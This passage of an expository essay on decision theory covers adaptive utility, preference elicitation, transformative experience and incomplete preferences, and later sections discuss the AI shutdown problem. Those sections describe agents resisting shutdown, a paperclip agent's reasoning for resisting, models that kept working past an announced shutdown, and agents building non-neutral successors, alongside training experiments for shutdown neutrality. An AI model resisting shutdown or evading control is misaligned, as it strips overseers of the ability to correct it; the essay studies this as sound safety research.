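| Familiar food, then the new one | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| New food, then whichever she prefers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The 0.8 is the average of 1, which she gets by repeating the new food if she liked it, and 0.6, which she gets by returning to the familiar food if she didn't. Trying the new food lowers her expected enjoyment of the first meal by 0.1 and raises that of the second by 0.2. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, call this kind of exploration an investment that yields information.

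The more meals she has ahead of her, the less promising the new food needs to be. With n meals, she should try it first if her chance of liking it is above 3/(3 + 2n). This threshold is 60 percent for one meal, about 43 percent for two and 13 percent for ten. Houlding derives a similar result for a choice between apples and bananas, where an apple is worth 1 and a banana is worth either 0 or 2. Even someone who is 90 percent sure that she will dislike bananas should try one if she has ten pieces of fruit to choose. He also shows that delaying a given piece of information can lower its value but never raise it, because the information can then improve fewer choices.

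Impatience could make her stay with the familiar food. If she multiplies the value of the second meal by a discount factor, trying the new food is better only when that factor is above 0.5. She could also stay with the familiar food because one meal may be an unreliable guide, as when somebody eats her first banana before it is ripe. Suppose her verdict after one meal matches her lasting taste with probability q. After a favourable verdict, the new food has an expected utility of q at the second meal, so the plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5q + 0.3. That is more than 1.2 only if q is above 0.8.

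Cyert and DeGroot also claimed that the prospect of learning should affect her first choice even if she will learn the same thing whatever she chooses, but Houlding thinks they were mistaken. Suppose a shop will give her a free sample of the new food between the two meals. Eating the familiar food first is now worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and eating the new food first is still worth 1.3. She should start with the familiar food, just as she would if she could never learn anything. But Houlding's correction depends on the first choice leaving her later options open. Suppose she could also prepay for two familiar meals, at a discount that makes the pair worth 1.35. Without the free sample, prepaying would be her best option. If she knows the sample is coming, she should instead buy one meal at a time and expect 1.4, so in cases like this the prospect of learning does affect her first choice, as Cyert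 and DeGroot claimed.

Sometimes the consumer will notice only that an experience was better or worse than she expected. Houlding gives the example of a woman who owns an unreliable machine and is unsure how much the unreliability bothers her. She has three opportunities to replace the machine and cannot undo the replacement. If she acts on her initial estimate throughout, she replaces the machine at once, for a total utility of −1.5. If she keeps it for one period and then replaces it only if the experience was worse than she expected, her expected utility is −1.42.

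There is some evidence that shoppers think ahead in this way. Houlding describes a study in which Erdem and Keane analysed three years of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the purchases slightly better than one in which they always buy whatever looks best at the moment. The study supports adaptive utility only indirectly, since its shoppers were unsure how well each detergent cleaned, not how much they cared about clean clothes.

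Cyert and DeGroot hoped that learning could also explain the choices in Allais's paradox, which fit no fixed utility function. Houlding is sceptical because the gamblers receive no prize between their two choices, so they would have to learn their preferences just from being offered a gamble. He also doubts that learning explains fashions, and thinks real changes in taste are a more likely cause.

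### What a peek into the lunch box is worth

Doubt about her tastes also affects how much ordinary facts are worth to her. Suppose she has two closed lunch boxes, one with curry and one with stew, and doesn't know which is which. She would get a utility of 1 from the meal she prefers and 0 from the other. If she knows she prefers curry, looking inside raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If she thinks she is equally likely to prefer either, looking inside is worth nothing, because she still won't know which meal to take. Learning her taste without looking inside is also worth nothing, but learning both her taste and what is in the boxes is worth 0.5.

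These numbers come from one of Houlding's examples, with the meals added here. He also shows that information about the world can become less valuable as a person grows surer of what she wants. Suppose that in one state of mind she gets a utility of 1 from either meal, and in the other she gets 0 from curry and 2 from stew. If p is the probability of the first state of mind, looking inside is worth 1 − p. As p rises from one half to 1, she becomes surer of her tastes, but the value of looking falls to zero because she is increasingly sure that she doesn't care which meal she gets.

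The same approach covers uncertainty about one's own risk aversion, the dislike of gambles whose average monetary gain is zero. In another of Houlding's examples, a person's utility for a sum r between 0 and 100 is a rescaled version of log(r + θ), where θ is 10, 20 or 30 and a lower θ means greater risk aversion. The least she would accept in place of a coin toss for 100 or nothing is about 23 if she knows that θ is 10, and about 32 if she knows that it is 30. If she thinks the three values equally likely, the figure is about 28, so being unsure how cautious she is does not by itself make her more cautious.

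Houlding pairs risk aversion with **trial aversion**, a reluctance to try things whose utility one does not yet know. For a single meal, the utilities already include any such reluctance. The familiar food has a utility of 0.6 because the diner likes it exactly as much as a 60 percent chance of a meal she loves and a 40 percent chance of one she hates. Somebody who disliked that gamble more would give the familiar food a higher utility. Once the utilities are set, a diner who maximises adaptive utility applies no further penalty to new food, and the chance to learn makes trying it more attractive. A diner who still refuses the new food when she has two meals ahead of her may be discounting the second heavily, or may doubt that one taste will tell her much. If neither is true, refusing lowers her expected utility by 0.1.

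### The scale problem

All these averages require the candidate utility functions to share a scale. Multiplying only one candidate by a positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but can change the average enough to reverse the choice, as Houlding shows in an example with two options and two equally likely states of mind.

| | State of mind 1 | State of mind 2 | Average | State of mind 2, tripled | New average |
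|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Option B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The change makes A win instead of B. Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of the diner's plans for her two meals. If we double her utilities in the case where she dislikes the new food, the familiar food is worth 1.2 in that case, and eating it twice beats trying the new food by 1.8 to 1.6. Changing a candidate's zero doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every plan as long as her choice doesn't influence which candidate is correct.

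Boutilier calls the quantity in these calculations "expected expected utility", because it averages over both outcomes and utility functions. He looked for conditions under which maximising it makes sense. As Houlding explains, his answer depends on **extremum equivalence**, the condition that all candidate utility functions share the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. One then sets the utility of the best outcome to the same value under every candidate, say 1, and that of the worst to another, say 0. Choosing an option becomes a two-stage gamble, in which a utility function is drawn first and then an outcome, and the usual axioms apply to it.

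Houlding finds the assumption too strong for many decisions. If the only outcomes are an apple and a banana, one candidate utility function may rank the apple best and another may rank it worst. One could add outcomes that everyone ranks best and worst, such as a fortune and a painful death, but the person might still care more about the difference between those two in one state of mind than in another.

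His alternative is to evaluate pairs, each made up of an outcome and a state of mind. The best pair gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and gambles between these two fix the rest. He illustrates this with a patient choosing a treatment. Each treatment has a score t for speed of recovery and a score s for freedom from side effects, both between 0 and 1. In one state of mind she cares only about speed, and her utility is t. In the other she cares equally about both, and her utility is some rescaling of 0.5s + 0.5t. Suppose she judges that a perfect result in the balanced state of mind is as good as a 70 percent chance of a perfect result in the speed-only state, with the worst result as the alternative. She puts the worst result in the balanced state at 20 percent. Her utility in the balanced state must then run from 0.2 to 0.7, which makes it 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t) + 0.2. (Houlding prints 0.4 and 0.3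 for the two constants, which do not fit his own equations.)

The two methods can recommend different treatments. Suppose the fast treatment has t = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the gentle one has t = 0.5 and s = 0.9, and the patient thinks it 20 percent likely that she cares only about speed. The gentle treatment scores higher under Boutilier's scaling, by 0.66 to 0.62, but the fast one scores higher under Houlding's, by 0.56 to 0.54.

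Houlding's method is more general, but it requires the patient to say how she would choose between gambles whose prizes include her own state of mind, which nobody could ever offer her. Houlding acknowledges this and replies that the completeness axiom already requires hypothetical choices. It does, but imagining an unusual outcome is easier than comparing satisfaction across two sets of tastes. That comparison resembles the old problem of deciding whether one person enjoys a meal more than another does, and it is hard to see what evidence would show the patient that her 70 percent should have been 60.

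### Asking instead of tasting

Nobody can try out a miscarriage to learn how bad it would be. When a decision involves such outcomes, an adviser has to ask the person how she values them. The traditional method is the standard gamble, in which an interviewer varies the odds of a lottery until the person likes it exactly as much as the outcome, just as the walker liked a lottery as much as her comfortable stroll. In a medical version, the gamble is a pill that either cures a condition or causes a painless death. Measuring one utility can take many questions, and they are hardest to answer near the point of indifference.

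Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, tried to shorten these interviews for women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. Both tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome raised the risk of miscarriage. The riskier test was more accurate and could be done earlier. The model had 108 possible outcomes, which combined the type of test, the condition of the fetus, whether the pregnancy was lost, whether the woman knew the diagnosis and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. Clinicians had often used a single utility function for everybody, and so recommended testing for all women over 35. In the model, however, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

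Their program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women's answers. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the average utility of each outcome.
2. Estimate how much the woman would lose, on average, by following this strategy instead of the one that is best for her true utilities. To do this, the program draws many utility functions from the distribution and finds the loss for each.
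3. Stop and recommend the strategy if the expected loss is below a chosen threshold.
4. Otherwise, ask the yes-or-no question with the highest value of information, and update the distribution on her answer.

Each question has the form "is your utility for this outcome above s?", put as a choice between the outcome and a gamble. A smaller example shows how the program chooses s. Suppose one option has a known utility of 0.6, and the other leads to an outcome whose utility could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Without asking anything, the program would recommend the first option. If it asks whether the unknown utility is above 0.6, there is a 40 percent chance of a yes, in which case the second option has an expected utility of 0.8. The expected utility after asking is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the question is worth 0.08. Asking about 0.5 instead is worth 0.075,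 and asking about 0.2 is worth nothing because the program would have no reason to switch after either answer. Learning the exact utility would also be worth only 0.08, since the best choice depends only on whether that utility is above or below 0.6.

Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best s for a given outcome always lies at a point where two strategies are equally good, so the program has a manageable number of questions to compare. The questions also tend to be easy, because the point where the program's recommendation would change is often far from the woman's own point of indifference. In their tests, the average distance between the two points was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.41 for the first question.

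They tested the program on the recorded utility functions of 51 pregnant women, estimating the distribution from four fifths of them and simulating interviews with the rest. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, interviews averaged 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's assumed age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter threshold, interviews averaged 5.9 to 9 questions and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. No interview took more than 16 questions.

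These interviews are very short for a model with 108 outcomes. But the worst loss under the looser threshold was 0.28, so a woman with unusual preferences could still get bad advice after a short interview. The sample was also too small for the program to learn how utilities for different outcomes are related. Because the women's recorded answers were taken as correct, the test could not reveal mistakes in them.

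The program looks only one question ahead. In the lunch-box example, an interviewer who did the same would never start, because neither piece of information is worth anything without the other. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole interview as a sequence of decisions, in which each question carries a penalty and the adviser can stop at any time. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models choices made over time by an agent that cannot directly see the state it is in.) Planning the whole sequence avoids the problem but takes much more computation, and Chajewska and colleagues regarded the full calculation as intractable.

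More recent work uses language models to conduct the interview in ordinary language. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues had models ask people open-ended questions about, for example, what they like to read. The answers were often more informative about what people wanted than the instructions they wrote unprompted. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, so an interview may help form a preference as well as uncover it.

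Language models do not necessarily make good use of the answers. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Linlu Qiu and colleagues, 2025), models recommended flights to simulated users over five rounds. The models improved little after the first round, while a program that applied Bayes' theorem kept improving. Training the models to imitate that program's guesses made them better at recommending flights and at other kinds of recommendation. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better without this training. The result still supports keeping an explicit probability distribution over utilities, as Chajewska and colleagues did.

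### Experiences that change the chooser

An interview relies on the person being able to say something useful about outcomes she has never experienced. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that she cannot do this for some of life's largest decisions. Paul's main example is having a first child. Paul thinks people usually choose by imagining what each life would be like for them and asking which they would prefer. But a person can learn what it is like to have a child of her own only by having one, much as she can learn the taste of a durian only by eating it. Paul argues that if she cannot know what the experience would be like, she cannot give it a utility, and so she cannot compare expected utilities.

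Having a child may also change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it, and "personally transformative" if it changes her central preferences. Having a child can be both, whereas tasting durian for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replied in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that she doesn't need to know the utility of parenthood, because she can assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose life without children is worth 0.6 to her. From what parents like her report, she thinks it 70 percent likely that parenthood would be worth 0.9 and 30 percent likely that it would be worth 0.2. The expected utility of parenthood is 0.69, which is higher than 0.6, so she should have a child. The diner makes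 the same calculation for a single meal, except that a parent cannot go back to the familiar option afterwards.

Paul objects that someone who decides this way relies on statistics about other people instead of her own view of her future, and that this is inauthentic for so personal a choice. The objection seems weak as a point about rationality. People sensibly rely on others' reports about surgery or emigration, and a woman can care deeply about her future while admitting that she cannot picture it. A more practical difficulty is that parents' reports may support only a wide range of probabilities. She could still choose, but she would need one of the rules for imprecise beliefs.

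Pettigrew's reply therefore answers the argument from ignorance, but not the argument from personal change. Suppose a woman deciding whether to have a child knows everything relevant. By her present utility function, a life without children is worth 0.7 and parenthood 0.4. If she has a child, she will come to value parenthood at 0.9. If she doesn't, her utilities will stay the same. She should not have a child if she judges by her present preferences, but she should if she judges each life by the preferences she would have in it, because 0.9 is more than 0.7. Learning more about her tastes would not help her decide which preferences to use.

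The scale problem also gets worse. When she was only unsure which fixed utility function she had, shifting the zero of one candidate did not affect her choice. Now her choice determines which function she will have, so the zero matters too. Lowering all of her future self's utilities by 0.3 would leave that self's preferences unchanged, but parenthood would be worth 0.6 instead of 0.9, making it the worse choice under the second way of judging as well.

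In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. If this example includes only her present and future selves and keeps the original zero, she should have a child if her present self's weight is below 0.4. He does not think rationality dictates one set of weights, so two women with the same evidence and the same present and future utilities could reasonably decide differently.

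## A chooser who cannot rank two options

The diner in the last section had tastes that she could discover by eating. A student choosing between two careers may have no preference between them to discover. She has offers from a law firm (A) and an orchestra (B), knows what both lives are like, and finds neither better than the other. The law firm then adds a $1,000 signing bonus, making its offer A+. She prefers A+ to A, but she still finds neither A+ nor B better than the other.

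If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would have preferred whichever option came with the bonus. Two options between which she is indifferent are equally good to her, so anything better than one is also better than the other. Since the bonus did not settle her choice, she was not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives a more everyday example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but who prefers mint with the chips to mint without them.

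### When every utility function must agree

No single utility function can represent the student's preferences. It would have to score A the same as B, and A+ the same as B, but A+ higher than A. Two functions together can represent them. In the table, one gives more weight to income and the other to music, and each $1,000 raises both scores by 1.

| | Income-minded utility | Music-minded utility | Average |
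|---|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| A+ (law and $1,000) | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B (music) | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The student finds one option at least as good as another if both functions score it at least as high, and strictly better if at least one of them also scores it higher. So she prefers A+ to A. The two functions rank A and B in opposite orders, and do the same with A+ and B, so she has no preference in either case. A large enough bonus would give her one. With a bonus of $4,000, the law firm's offer would score 12 and 8, and she would prefer it to the orchestra.

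Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. In 1962 he showed that without it, if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that gives a higher score to whatever the agent prefers. But the function may also give different scores to options that the agent does not rank. The average in the last column is such a function. It correctly puts A+ above A, but it also puts A+ above B, a pair the student does not rank, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which pairs the student leaves unranked.

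In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this loss by using a set of utility functions. They proved that if preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The diner's scale problem does not arise here. The two columns are never added together, so tripling the music-minded scores changes none of the comparisons.

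A set of utility functions behaves much like a bettor's set of probabilities. Suppose the student could also take a teaching post that scores 5 on both functions. She has no preference between teaching and A, or between teaching and B, but she prefers a coin toss between A and B to teaching, because the toss has an expected utility of 6 on both functions. An agent can also have a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions at once. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* removes completeness from a standard set of axioms that yields a probability function and a utility function together. The remaining axioms yield a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Nau needs a stronger axiom to turn every member of the set into an ordinary pair of one probability function and one utility function.

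The two columns might also describe a student with uncertain utility. If she thought the two functions equally likely, A and B would tie at 6 and the bonus would break the tie. With any other probabilities she would already prefer A or B. She would also have a reason to learn which function was hers, since that would raise her expected utility from 6 to 8. The student with incomplete preferences has no true function to find. An observer may struggle to tell the two students apart, because the uncertain student may put off deciding in the hope of learning more. If she cannot put a precise probability on each function, she too may fail to rank A+ and B.

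### From A+ to B to A

In the standard money pump for incomplete preferences, the student has accepted A+ and someone offers to swap it for B. She has no preference between them, so she may agree. Later, someone offers to swap B for A, and again she may agree. She now has A when she could have kept A+, so she is $1,000 worse off by her own standards.

From A she may go back to B, then to law with a $1,000 pay cut, and so on. She can lose $4,000 before the next law offer scores 4 and 0, which is worse than B on the music-minded function and no better on the other. But each step is permitted, not required. An agent with cyclical preferences, who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, must either make every losing trade or act against a preference. The student can stop at any point without acting against a preference.

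She can avoid trading down from A+ to A by never choosing an option worse than one she has already given up. Once she has swapped A+ for B, this rule forbids A, so she keeps B. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, since she has none between A and B.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent finds the acceptable plans among those still open to it and picks one that no other plan beat at an earlier point. Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycles of the kind just described, and proves that an agent that looks ahead and follows the rule never ends up with an outcome it ranks below another it could have reached.

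The result extends to choices that involve chance. For an agent that simply picks the best-looking plan at every step, it requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from its own predicted choices does not need this condition, but Petersen also shows that working backwards is not enough without the extra clause about earlier plans. All these guarantees apply to choices the agent can foresee. Someone who unknowingly turns down the first step towards a better job will regret it whether or not her preferences are complete.

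### Whether the past should matter

A second student holds B and has never had an offer from the law firm. If someone offers her A, she is permitted to accept it, but the student who gave up A+ is not, although the two have the same tastes and face the same two futures. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), thinks that a rational person's preferences between options should not depend on the past in this way.

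With that premise, the money pump becomes an argument for completeness. If the newcomer may swap B for A, so may the student who once had A+. She may therefore go from A+ to A by permissible steps, even if she foresees the whole series. If it is never rational to take a foreseeable loss like that, at least one of the steps must be impermissible. The only way to make it impermissible without considering the past is to require her to prefer one of two options she could not rank.

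The premise resembles the sensible advice to ignore sunk costs, but that advice is for people who choose a worse option because of what they have already spent, such as someone who sits through a bad film because she paid for the ticket. The student's history only settles a choice that her preferences leave open, so she is not choosing a worse option when she keeps B. Elga's bettor was in the same position after she refused the first of her two bets, and anyone who thinks the bettor could reasonably stick to a plan should think the same of the student.

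Thornley replies that the dispute hardly matters for designing artificial agents. Even if it is irrational to make a plan and keep to it for its own sake, an agent can clearly do so, and one that does loses nothing to the money pump. It then has no reason to fill in its preferences to protect itself. The reply works only if the agent remembers what it has given up and keeps following the rule, so an agent with incomplete preferences needs a reliable memory, unlike one with complete preferences.

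### Hare's two boxes

Gaps cause a different problem in a single choice made under uncertainty. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare imagines two opaque boxes, and his case can be adapted to the student. Somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he puts the law contract in the left box and the orchestra contract in the right. If it lands tails, he does the reverse. Either way, he adds $1,000 to the right box (Hare's version adds $1). The student may take one box, but she doesn't know how the coin landed.

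| | If heads | If tails | Expected utility on both functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | A: 8 and 4 | B: 4 and 8 | 6 |
| Right box | B and $1,000: 5 and 9 | A and $1,000: 9 and 5 | 7 |

There is a good argument for taking the right box. Each box gives her an even chance of either career, but only the right one adds the money. She prefers A with the money to A, and B with the money to B, so independence and transitivity imply that she prefers the right box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a general principle behind such arguments. Roughly, it requires her to prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of better prizes.

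There is also an argument that she need not take it. If she knew the coin had landed heads, she would be choosing between A alone and B with $1,000. If she knew it had landed tails, she would be choosing between B alone and A+. She would have no preference in either case, and she knows this before she chooses. So, on this argument, not knowing how the coin landed should not require her to take a box that she would be free to leave if she knew everything.

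Hare favours taking the money, as his title suggests, and comparing expected utilities helps to show why. On the income-minded function, the right box is worse by 3 if the coin landed heads and better by 5 if it landed tails. On the music-minded function, it is better by 5 on heads and worse by 3 on tails. The student has no preference in either case because the two functions rank the boxes differently. But the rankings reverse between heads and tails, and when she averages over the coin, the right box is better by 1 on both functions. The second argument treats "no preference if heads" and "no preference if tails" as if they were two ties, which would add up to another tie.

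The boxes also show how free information can lead to a loss. Before looking, the student must take the right box. After looking, she may take either, so she could take the left box whichever way the coin landed. That plan is worse on both functions than always taking the right box. As in the money pump, she avoids the loss if she decides in advance and keeps to her decision.

### Do gaps close when the agent plans ahead?

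Some AI researchers suspect that an agent with incomplete preferences would gradually come to act as if they were complete. John Wentworth once argued that such an agent could safely refuse to trade either of two options it couldn't rank for the other. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdraw that claim and argue that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow a strategy worse than another by its own preferences. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* accordingly describes incomplete preferences as tending to become complete.

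Suppose the student will receive one of two offers next year, with equal probability. Accepting the first would add 3 to her income-minded utility and take 1 from her music-minded utility, and accepting the second would do the same with the two functions swapped. If she considers either offer alone, she has no preference between accepting and refusing. But planning to accept whichever offer comes has an expected gain of 1 on both functions, while planning to refuse has a gain of 0. So she should plan to accept, and she will then behave exactly like someone who maximises the average of the two functions.

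Petersen calls the loss of gaps through repeated choice "trammelling". He argues that it is harmless when the agent can foresee its choices. Suppose a mule that cannot compare hay with water arbitrarily picks hay and walks towards it. An observer can now predict where the mule will end up, but the mule has not necessarily acquired a preference for hay. Petersen also proves that no trammelling occurs when the agent is unaware of some later choices, as long as those choices bring no new outcomes. If they do, the agent still chooses arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups of mutually comparable ones.

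This last result assumes that comparability is transitive. For the student it is not, because she can compare law plus $4,000 with A and with B, but not A with B. The result is more useful for an agent whose options fall into separate groups, where no bonus is large enough to make options from different groups comparable.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the argument moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. If it picks a plan to stop people from switching it off, it matters little that it might have picked another.

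### Agents without a preference about when they shut down

Nate Soares and colleagues framed the "shutdown problem" in 2015, and Thornley proposes to solve it with incomplete preferences. In his version, the problem is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent with complete preferences would have to be exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one. Any small improvement to the long life would then give it a reason to resist shutdown, just as a bonus settles the choice for an indifferent student. If the agent cannot rank the two lives, a small improvement does not give it that reason.

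Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. By his definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. No improvement to a longer trajectory should make the agent prefer it to a shorter one.

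An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be little use. Thornley replies that a competent agent would almost never face such a choice, because any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Resisting only shifts the probabilities, and usually requires giving something up. Someone who has no preference between the flavours on a prize wheel would not bribe the ice-cream seller to bias it. He argues that the agent likewise would not give anything up to shift probability between earlier and later shutdowns. He calls this condition Neutrality.

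His example is an agent that has come to care only about making paperclips.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the rows one column at a time and allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip in each column. This would often be bad reasoning for a person. Paying a blackmailer leaves you poorer whether or not he later smashes your windscreen, but it may still make sense because it makes the smashing less likely. Thornley replies that the argument for paying depends on a preference for an intact windscreen, while his agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life.

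Neutrality does not decide between two actions when one is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. Thornley adds conditions under which the agent sums its utility across the possible times of shutdown and ignores how likely each one is. Suppose one action earns a user $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, and another, a long-term investment, earns nothing if it comes early and $3 if it comes late. The totals are 2 and 3, so the agent makes the investment.

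The same sum reveals a weak point. Suppose the paperclip agent would take surviving after resistance as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2. Resisting now totals 10 and allowing shutdown totals 4, so the agent resists. Thornley argues that it would then resist with as little effort as possible, because surviving after a feeble effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his version of the example, a feeble effort raises the chance of late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects that surviving after allowing shutdown would usually lead the agent to predict more paperclips than surviving after resisting, since it suggests that people will let the agent carry on. Both replies are guesses about what an advanced agent would believe.

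### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary training rewards an agent for finding the best action and repeating it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a reward designed to produce random choice between lengths. The agent plays a small grid game several times over. It collects coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

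λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the greatest coin value it could collect at this length. Dividing by m means that the best short run and the best long run earn the same basic reward. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the previous length in the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as many coins as possible.

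The first agents were very simple and learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In an updated account of the paper, the networks scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing evenly between two. Networks with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral networks also collected a larger share of the coins at their chosen length, 74 percent compared with 64 to 67 percent. The updated account suggests that random choice may have kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

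Cullen and colleagues gave similar training to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using written multiple-choice tasks. Qwen's probability of choosing a longer run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. A harder test measured whether the models would accept a lower score to change the time of shutdown, a choice they had not practised. In one prompt, about a speech for a mayor, the speech would score 4 after an early shutdown and 9 after a late one if the model did nothing, and the chance of a late shutdown was 40 percent. If the model spent time raising that chance to 70 percent, the scores would be 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral model should never do it.

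| | Average probability of interfering, before | After | Prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to the new task, although a probability of 0.23 or 0.30 is still well above zero. Control tests suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen would interfere when doing so improved the score at every length, which was the correct behavior. Llama remained reluctant even then, so it may have learned to avoid the interfering option in general. Both models were small by the standards of 2026 and only picked from lists, and neither had a goal of its own that shutdown would frustrate. The case that worries Thornley, a capable agent with bad goals and the means to resist, remains untested.

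### What neutrality costs, and whether it is needed

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the method makes agents less useful, because a longer life often lets an agent do more good. Suppose the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 99. An ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 99. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 50 on average, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because the researchers measure its success relative to the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. An agent that met Thornley's further conditions would not choose at random in practice, but it would still give up the extra half point on the mayor's speech.

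Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks. The theorem behind it assumes that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its effects. An agent that cared about people's wishes would care about the tampering itself, at least once they had asked it to stop, and it might also take the request as a sign that carrying on would end badly. Thorstad finds the experimental evidence of resistance weak. In the most thorough study he discusses, three of thirteen models kept working past an announced shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time, but clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance.

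These points are relevant to how often an agent would resist shutdown, and so to how much usefulness is worth giving up to prevent that resistance. Thornley offers neutrality as a backup for agents that have not learned to care about people's wishes, and these points do not show that it would fail for those agents. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by modelling shutdown as a game in which a machine must satisfy human preferences it does not fully know.

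A neutral agent might also build other agents that are not neutral. A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley's earlier statement of the proposal, thinks that a paperclip agent would prefer to build a successor openly, because it would reason as if nobody were going to shut it down. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would also be neutral. To build a capable helper that is not neutral, it would probably have to run a training process, which people could watch for, and it would face the same difficulty as its designers in making the new agent want the right things. The commenter also doubts that training could instil the required preferences, but the 2026 experiments are some evidence that it could.

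## A manager whose model of the factory is wrong

The bettor, the diner and the student each lacked a probability or a utility. A factory manager can have both and still choose badly because her model of the factory leaves something out. In *Coping with Complexity* (1984), the social scientists Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod proposed that she might do better if disappointments changed what she wanted.

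Their manager divides a fixed amount of labour between production and maintenance. Each period she assigns x units to production. She believes that output y follows the rule

y = −x² + bx,

but she does not know b. After each period she works out the value of b that would explain her latest output, which is y/x + x. If her model is right, the best choice for the next period is half of that estimate.

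In fact, someone is stealing from the factory. True output is −x² + bx + c, where c is negative. The thief takes the same amount whatever the manager does, so the best choice is still b/2. But because she does not know about the theft, she estimates b as b + c/x, which is too low, and assigns too little labour to production.

### Why correct predictions keep her stuck

The manager stops adjusting when her estimate tells her to repeat her last choice. This happens when x = (b + c/x)/2, or 2x² − bx − c = 0. The larger solution is

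x* = (b + √(b² + 8c))/4.

With b = 10 and c = −8, she settles at x = 4 and produces −16 + 40 − 8 = 16. Her estimate of b is 8, so her model predicts −16 + 32 = 16, which matches her output. If she assigned 5 units instead, she would produce 17.

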